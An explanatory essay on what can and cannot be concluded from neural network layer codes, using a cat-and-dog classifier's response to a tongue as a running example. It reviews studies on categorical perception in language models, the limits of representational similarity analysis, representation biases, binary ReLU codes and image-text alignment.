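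If the tongue does affect the odds, retraining can show whether the network learned to use it from the photographs. Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test for backgrounds by training a classifier on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone was only 15%, close to guessing. If the original cat and dog network responded to tongues because they were more common in one class, a network trained on photographs with equally common tongues in both classes should respond less to an added tongue.

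### From test results to conclusions

The table lists what each result permits a researcher to conclude about a layer, and what it leaves open.

| Test result | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Two images have very different codes | The layer discriminates between these two images | Whether the difference has anything to do with class |
| The categoricality index is no higher than in the untrained twin | Training has not measurably strengthened the grouping by class | Whether a probe could still find the class |
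| The index is higher than in the twin, and between-class distances are the larger ones | Training has brought images of one class closer together relative to images of different classes | Whether they share a background, colour or shape |
| A probe fails on new images | This probe could not extract the class from the code | Whether a better or more complex probe could |
| A probe succeeds equally well on the layer and on its untrained twin | The code contains information related to class, and training need not have produced it | Whether later layers use the information |
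| A probe succeeds, but drops to guessing when backgrounds are random | The probe relied on the background | Whether a probe trained on random backgrounds would succeed |
| A probe still succeeds when tongues and backgrounds are balanced | The code contains class information that doesn't depend on either | Whether it depends on fur, ears or another feature |
| In the balanced set, distances follow the tongue and not the class | The layer's distances reflect this aspect of appearance more than class | Whether the tongue affects the label later on |
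| Adding a tongue to many animals raises the odds of dog, and a control edit does not | The network uses the tongue as evidence for "dog" | Whether the training photographs justify it |
| Adding a tongue changes the early code, but not the odds, even for ambiguous animals | For these images, the network treats the tongue as a matter of appearance | Whether the same holds for other poses and breeds |

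## What may be concluded from a layer's code

When a layer's distance peaks exactly where the class changes, the peak may come from a change in the input that happens to fall at the same step. The peak alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the layer represents the class.

### A jump in the input at the class boundary

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, describes such a case in six language models. Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into short sentences, recorded each layer's average code for each number, and measured the cosine distance between the codes of every pair. Two formulas competed to predict these distances:

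gradual: d(x, y) = |log x − log y|

with a boundary: d(x, y) = |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits, and the same as above if not

For 8 and 9, both formulas give 0.12. For 9 and 10, the first gives 0.11 and the second 1.11.

The formula with a boundary ranked the distances more accurately than the gradual formula in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. Its correlation with the measured distances was 0.02 to 0.09 higher on average, and 0.16 to 0.48 higher when Cacioli repeated the test around 100. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step elsewhere. Around 15, where the number of digits stays the same, the gradual formula did better.

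This looks like categorical perception, but most of the models could not name the categories. Only two of the five instruction-tuned models placed a boundary near 10 when asked whether a number had one digit or two. The sixth model was not instruction-tuned, so its answers were uninformative.

Cacioli attributes the extra distance to how numbers are written. The number 10 has one more character than 9 and, in four of the models, also one more token, the unit in which a language model reads text. As a check, Cacioli used temperatures from −20 to 100 °C. English speakers pass from "cold" to "hot" at around 22 °C, but 21 and 23 both have two digits. None of the six models showed extra distance there.

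The explanation is less complete for the two Llama models, for which 9 and 10 are each a single token. Nothing in their input marks the number of digits, so they must have learned the difference from how one-digit and two-digit numbers occur in text. The missing peak in the temperature check doesn't rule out that training on classes can produce one, because the line between hot and cold is vague and nobody trained these models to sort temperatures.

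The tongue resembles the step from 9 to 10, because in both cases the distance is large where the form of the input changes abruptly. If the generator had added the tongue at the very step where a dog became a cat, the early layers would have had a peak at the class boundary, and a researcher could have mistaken it for categorical perception. The way to avoid this mistake is to look for steps at which only one of the two things changes:

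| | Input changes abruptly | Input changes gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Class changes | A peak could have either cause | A peak is evidence of sensitivity to class |
| Class stays the same | A peak is evidence of sensitivity to the input | No peak expected |

The step from 9 to 10 belongs in the top left cell, the one from cold to hot in the top right, and the steps around 15 in the bottom right. Cacioli's main test has no example for the bottom left cell, because the number of digits is itself the class. Examples are easier to find with photographs, since an editor can add a tongue to a dog without changing its class.

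### Matching distance patterns

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, such as a network and a brain, in three steps:

1. Show both systems the same images.
2. In each system, measure the distance between the responses to every pair of images.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The RSA score is the correlation between the two systems' lists of distances between images. With 100 images, each list has 4,950 distances, one for each pair. The units of the two systems don't have to correspond, so researchers can compare layers of different sizes, or a layer with a brain scan. Zeman and colleagues used the same approach to compare layers with people's judgements of shape and class.

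A high RSA score doesn't show that two systems respond to the same features. Suppose the test photographs show two dogs on grass and two cats on sofas. One layer responds only to pointed ears, which only the cats have, and another responds only to green. Each layer gives both dogs one code and both cats another, and the distance between the two codes is the same in both layers. The RSA score is therefore 1, even though the layers respond to different features.

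Now suppose the photographs show one dog on grass, one dog on a sofa, one cat on grass and one cat on a sofa:

| Pair | Distance in the ear layer | Distance in the green layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass, dog on sofa | 0 | 1 |
| Dog on grass, cat on grass | 1 | 0 |
| Dog on grass, cat on sofa | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on sofa, cat on grass | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on sofa, cat on sofa | 1 | 0 |
| Cat on grass, cat on sofa | 0 | 1 |

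The score falls to −0.5, though neither layer has changed.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call the misleadingly high score a mimic effect and its dependence on the chosen images a modulation effect. They demonstrated both with two artificial systems whose formulas they knew. Each system represented objects by two features, but one measured similarity by the straight-line distance between objects' features and the other by the angle between them. For a set of birds and bicycles, distance and angle happened to vary together, so the systems' similarity patterns were highly correlated, while for dogs and aeroplanes the correlation was low.

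Dujmović and colleagues found the same problems with recordings from human and monkey visual cortex. They think mimic effects are likely in practice, because the categories in commonly used image sets form a hierarchy, which can produce similar distances in quite different systems. The remedy is to choose images in which the candidate features vary independently, as in the table.

Even with well-chosen images, RSA can't show what each unit in a layer responds to. A layer with one unit for dogs and another for cats gives dogs the code (1, 0) and cats the code (0, 1). A layer with a single unit that responds only to dogs gives dogs the code 1 and cats the code 0. Both layers produce the same pattern of distances.

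In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a difference. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and gave some of them an additional training objective that encouraged similar responses in units with the same preferred digit. Units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees, while those in the altered networks tended to specialize in one. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate.

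They then measured how similar the networks were to ordinary ones, with 20 training runs of each kind:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Altered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organization of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

CKA (centered kernel alignment), a relative of RSA, compares patterns of similarity, and Procrustes rotates one set of codes to fit the other as closely as possible. The last measure compares how the units group by their responses. It was bound to fall, because the additional goal targeted that grouping directly. The informative result is that none of the three standard scores differed significantly between the two kinds of network.

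The altered networks also behaved differently outside the test, correctly classifying 28.2% of heavily blurred digits, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary networks. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are informative about what can be read out of a layer for a given set of images, but don't determine how the layer is organized.

Two trained copies of the cat and dog network could likewise have the same distances at the tongue for different reasons. A few channels that respond to pink might change a lot in one copy, while many edge channels might change slightly in the other. Dividing each distance among the channels would reveal this difference, which the RSA score would not show.

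### Information that is present and information that is used

Neuroscientists have used RSA and similar methods to match the layers of image classifiers with the ventral visual stream, the brain's main pathway for recognizing objects. Early regions such as V1 usually correlate best with early layers, and late regions such as the inferotemporal cortex (IT) with late ones. But Sexton and Love (2022) argue in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* that two systems can share a lot of activity that plays no part in recognizing objects.

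They instead put brain activity into a network to see whether the network could still name the object. For each brain region and each layer of VGG-16 they tested, they fitted a linear map from the region's activity to the layer's activations. They then used the map to convert brain activity recorded for new images, put the result into the layer, and let the rest of the network produce a label. If V1 did the same job as an early layer, the network should have named objects most accurately when V1 activity was put into that layer.

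In two brain-scanning studies of people, every region of the ventral stream, including V1, produced the most accurate labels when Sexton and Love fed its activity into the network's later layers. A third study recorded from electrodes in monkeys, using images that didn't fit the network's labels, so they compared the network's output from the neural activity with its output for the image itself. Both V4, an intermediate region, and IT again matched later layers best. But when they analysed the monkey data by correlation, they found the usual pattern of early regions matching early layers.

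To reconcile the two results, they propose that IT sends information about the object back to earlier regions. Most of the activity in an early region would still follow simple properties of the image, which would explain the correlations, but a small part would carry information about class. The timing of the monkey recordings fits this. Overall activity in V4 first predicted later activity in IT, whereas information that could drive the network's decision first ran from IT to V4.

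One objection is that brain recordings may be too coarse to recreate an early layer, which contains far more detail than a late one. Sexton and Love reply that the method has no built-in bias against early layers, because it can find matches there when the data come from an image instead of a brain. They also found that VGG-16 tends to remove noise added to its layers. These replies don't fully answer the objection, because a brain scan has much less detail than an image. A late layer may be easier to imitate well enough to get the right label.

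The experiment also shows only that VGG-16 can use the information in V1 after a fitted formula has translated it, not whether the brain uses that information. Still, the results show that the bulk of a layer's or region's activity is a poor basis for judging it, because the part that can drive a decision may be small and carry different information.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the six language models, Cacioli also found that a distinction could be clear in a layer's code but have little effect on the model's output. At several layers, Cacioli shifted the code along the direction that separated one-digit from two-digit numbers, and measured how much this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger. The change was 0.621 at layer 5 but only 0.018 at layer 16, though the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers was much clearer in the middle and late layers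 than in the early ones. Shifts of the same size in random directions had almost no effect at either layer.

Part of the drop may come from the size of the push. Cacioli based that size on the weights of a linear probe, which tend to be smaller where the two groups lie farther apart. The pushes may therefore have been weakest in the layers with the clearest boundary. Scaling each push to the distance between the two groups would make the layers easier to compare.

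A similar test could show whether the cat and dog network uses the tongue. A researcher could take a picture of a dog with its tongue out, overwrite the channels that respond to pink with their values from an edited version without the tongue, and leave the other channels alone. If the odds of "dog" fell, and an equally large change to other channels had no such effect, the network would be using the pink channels. Replacing the layer's whole code would give no new information, because each layer receives only the output of the layer below, so the effect would be the same as showing the network the edited photograph. Replacing only some channels might produce a code that no real photograph produces, so the result would be more convincing if editing the photograph also lowered the odds of "dog".

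### Strong features and important features

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether the features that dominate a code are also those that matter most for the output. They trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks answered both perfectly on new lists.

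In the last layer before the output, the two features had equivalent roles, because both answers needed the same kind of simple decision step. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on what the experiments mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance in that layer's code and the hard one for only about 5%.

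A hypothetical layer with two units shows how this can happen. One unit is +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the other is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The sign of each unit determines the network's answer to the corresponding question. The easy feature accounts for 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance, and changing it moves the code three times as far as changing the hard one, even though each feature completely determines one answer.

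The hard feature is also easier to disturb. A push of slightly more than 1 reverses the answer to the hard question, while the easy one needs a push of more than 3. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the hard feature needed a much smaller push in their trained networks. Pushing the code along one feature's direction reversed the answer to the question about that feature and did not change the other answer unless the push was extremely large.

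They traced the imbalance to two main causes. One is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the code. When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The other cause is that a complex feature can be computed in several ways, and its variance can be spread over the steps of the computation. How common a feature is also matters, since features present in 10% of the training examples took up less of the code than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

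For images, the bias depended on the architecture and the task. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. In plain convolutional networks, colour was strongest in the final pooling layer. In ResNets, which have shortcuts between layers, shape was strongest, even though they also learned colour most easily. When the pictures showed three objects and each question had only two possible answers, colour and texture were stronger than shape in both kinds of network. Because the bias varied in this way, no fixed correction could convert a feature's strength into its importance.

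The imbalance affects most of the common ways of studying a layer. A plot of the two directions in which the codes vary most showed two clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. In RSA, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Lampinen and colleagues also report similarly biased results with cosine similarity, on which neural distance is based.

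The distance at the tongue is therefore a poor measure of the tongue's importance, both in the early layers, where it is large, and in the last hidden layer, where it is small. The change in the odds of "dog" is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how much of the code the tongue takes up.

Such tests still can't guarantee a complete account of the network, because researchers can only test the features they have thought of, and they often find those features with the same methods that favour the strong ones. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step uses the information, yet an observer without the key couldn't find it in any of them. This is very slow, and there is no sign that image classifiers do anything like it, but it proves that a system can use a feature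 that researchers can't find in its code.

### On/off codes

If the strength of a response can mislead, one could record only which units are active. In a ReLU network, a unit is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. Writing 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive unit gives a binary code. The distance between two codes is usually the Hamming distance, which is the number of places where they differ.

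He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, studied binary codes covering all of a network's ReLU units. In most of their well-trained networks, almost every training image had a unique code. The codes also contained information about class. For five convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, labelling each image by the nearest neighbours of its code was 98.6% to 99.5% accurate.

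Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, go further and try to describe each class by the codes it allows. Their smallest example is a network with two inputs that has to answer 1 if exactly one input is on. One hidden unit turns on if at least one input is on, and the other only if both are. The binary code lists the two inputs and then the two hidden units:

| Inputs that are on | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Binary code | Answer |
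|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Off | 0000 | 0 |
| Only the first | On | Off | 1010 | 1 |
| Only the second | On | Off | 0110 | 1 |
| Both | On | On | 1111 | 0 |

Of the 16 possible codes, class 1 allows two. If x₁ to x₄ are the four entries, the allowed codes are exactly those with

x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0

Yerrapati and colleagues express such conditions as polynomials that equal zero for every allowed code and call the full set of these polynomials the neural ideal of the class. In this example, the conditions explain the network completely: one input is on, the "at least one" unit is on, and the "both" unit is off.

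Their main theorem states that a network assigns an input to a class if and only if its code satisfies the conditions for that class. The proof assumes that inputs from different classes never share a code, which isn't true of ReLU networks in general. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and answers "dog" if the unit's output is greater than 2. Outputs of 1 and 3 have the same binary code, because the unit is on in both cases, but they lead to different answers.

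For larger networks, the list of allowed codes may be incomplete. Yerrapati and colleagues also applied their method to a digit network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, which has 2⁸⁰ possible hidden codes, or about 10²⁴. They build the list from the training images and prove that it eventually stops growing as more images are added, but the number of images needed could be enormous. If most images have codes of their own, as He and colleagues found, a new picture of a 3 will often have a code that isn't on the list for 3.

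Yerrapati and colleagues report that images of the same digit tend to have similar codes, but give no figures. Even a strong tendency wouldn't show whether the codes reflect class or appearance, because two 3s usually look alike. For the same reason, the accuracy that He and colleagues measured doesn't show which of the two the codes reflect.

Binary codes can even make the problem worse. In the invented layer used throughout, one unit responds to pink and the other to pointed ears:

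| Picture | Layer code | Binary code |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, mouth shut | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dog, tongue out | (5, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cat, mouth shut | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Cat, yawning | (5, 4) | (1, 1) |

The ear unit is on for all four animals, so the binary code loses the only difference between the classes but still records whether the tongue is showing. Two pictures of the same dog therefore have different codes, while a dog and a cat with their mouths shut have the same one.

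In a binary code for a whole network, most of the bits also come from the early layers. With the sizes assumed earlier, the cat and dog network has about 5.4 million ReLU units, with 76% in the first two convolutional layers and only 5% in the last two. The Hamming distance between the codes of two photographs would therefore depend mostly on layers that track local details of the image.

A more informative test would calculate the Hamming distance separately for each layer, using equal numbers of dogs and cats with and without visible tongues. Suppose changing the class altered more of a layer's units than changing whether the tongue was visible, and this wasn't true in the untrained twin. Then training would have made that layer's on/off pattern follow class more than tongue visibility.

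### Which layer counts as the first

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, January 2026) reported that images and words for the same thing have similar representations in the first layer of a model. This is compatible with the evidence that early layers follow edges and colours, because the "first layer" in the paper's title is not one of the early layers which that evidence describes.

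Their main model, Gemma 3 4B, combines a language model with a vision encoder, which is a complete image network trained separately beforehand. The encoder turns a picture into a series of codes for small patches, and the language model processes these codes along with the words of a question. "Layer one" is the first of the language model's 34 layers, so the entire encoder has processed a picture before it reaches that layer.

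Wybitul and colleagues took the language model's code for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer and subtracted the average code of 100 other words, which left what was distinctive about "Jupiter". Then they adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its code at the same layer pointed in a similar direction, and asked a different model, GPT-5, what the image showed. If GPT-5 recognized Jupiter, the word's code must have contained information about what Jupiter looks like.

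When GPT-5 was told the category, such as "animal", at layer 1 it recognized more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Without that hint, it reliably recognized only animals. It failed to recognize famous people and nationalities at every layer.

Success in this test is evidence of alignment, but failure may only mean that the search for an image went wrong. For example, recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 in Gemma, but a second model, InternVL 3 8B, had no such drop for animals. Some of the images contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing, so part of the alignment may depend on the model's ability to read. Many images that GPT-5 recognized would not be easy for a person to recognize.

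Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They compared the codes of image patches inside language models with the codes of words in almost three million picture captions. GPT-5 judged that at least one of the five closest words fitted the picture for 68% of patches, on average across 15 models and all the layers they studied. Two older methods, which compare patches with words outside any sentence, gave 32% and 24%.

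In nine of these models, Krojer and colleagues kept the vision encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the connector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. One of the encoders, DINOv2, had been trained on images without any text, and its patches still matched fitting words. Much of the organization by meaning must therefore exist in the encoder's output before the language model processes it.

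Krojer and colleagues also found that image patches entering the language model were usually closest to words from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, and not to words from its first layer. The number of a layer is therefore a poor guide to how far the processing of an image has advanced. What the layer receives is a better one:

| First layer of | What it receives | What its code reflects |
|---|---|---|
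| The cat and dog network | Patches of a few pixels | Mostly local changes in the image |
| A digit perceptron | All the pixels at once | The shape of the whole digit, with some grouping by class |
| The language model in Gemma 3 | The output of a complete vision encoder | Recognizable things such as animals and seasons |

Codes organized by meaning can also contain information about simpler properties. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) looked for independent directions of variation in the codes of image patches inside several language models. Some directions corresponded to kinds of object, others to a patch's position in the image, and a few appeared to correspond to colour. Object and position directions were more common in some layers than in others, and the pattern differed between models. The code of a patch showing a dog's tongue could therefore match the word "tongue" in a language model's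 first layer and still contain information about the tongue's position and colour.
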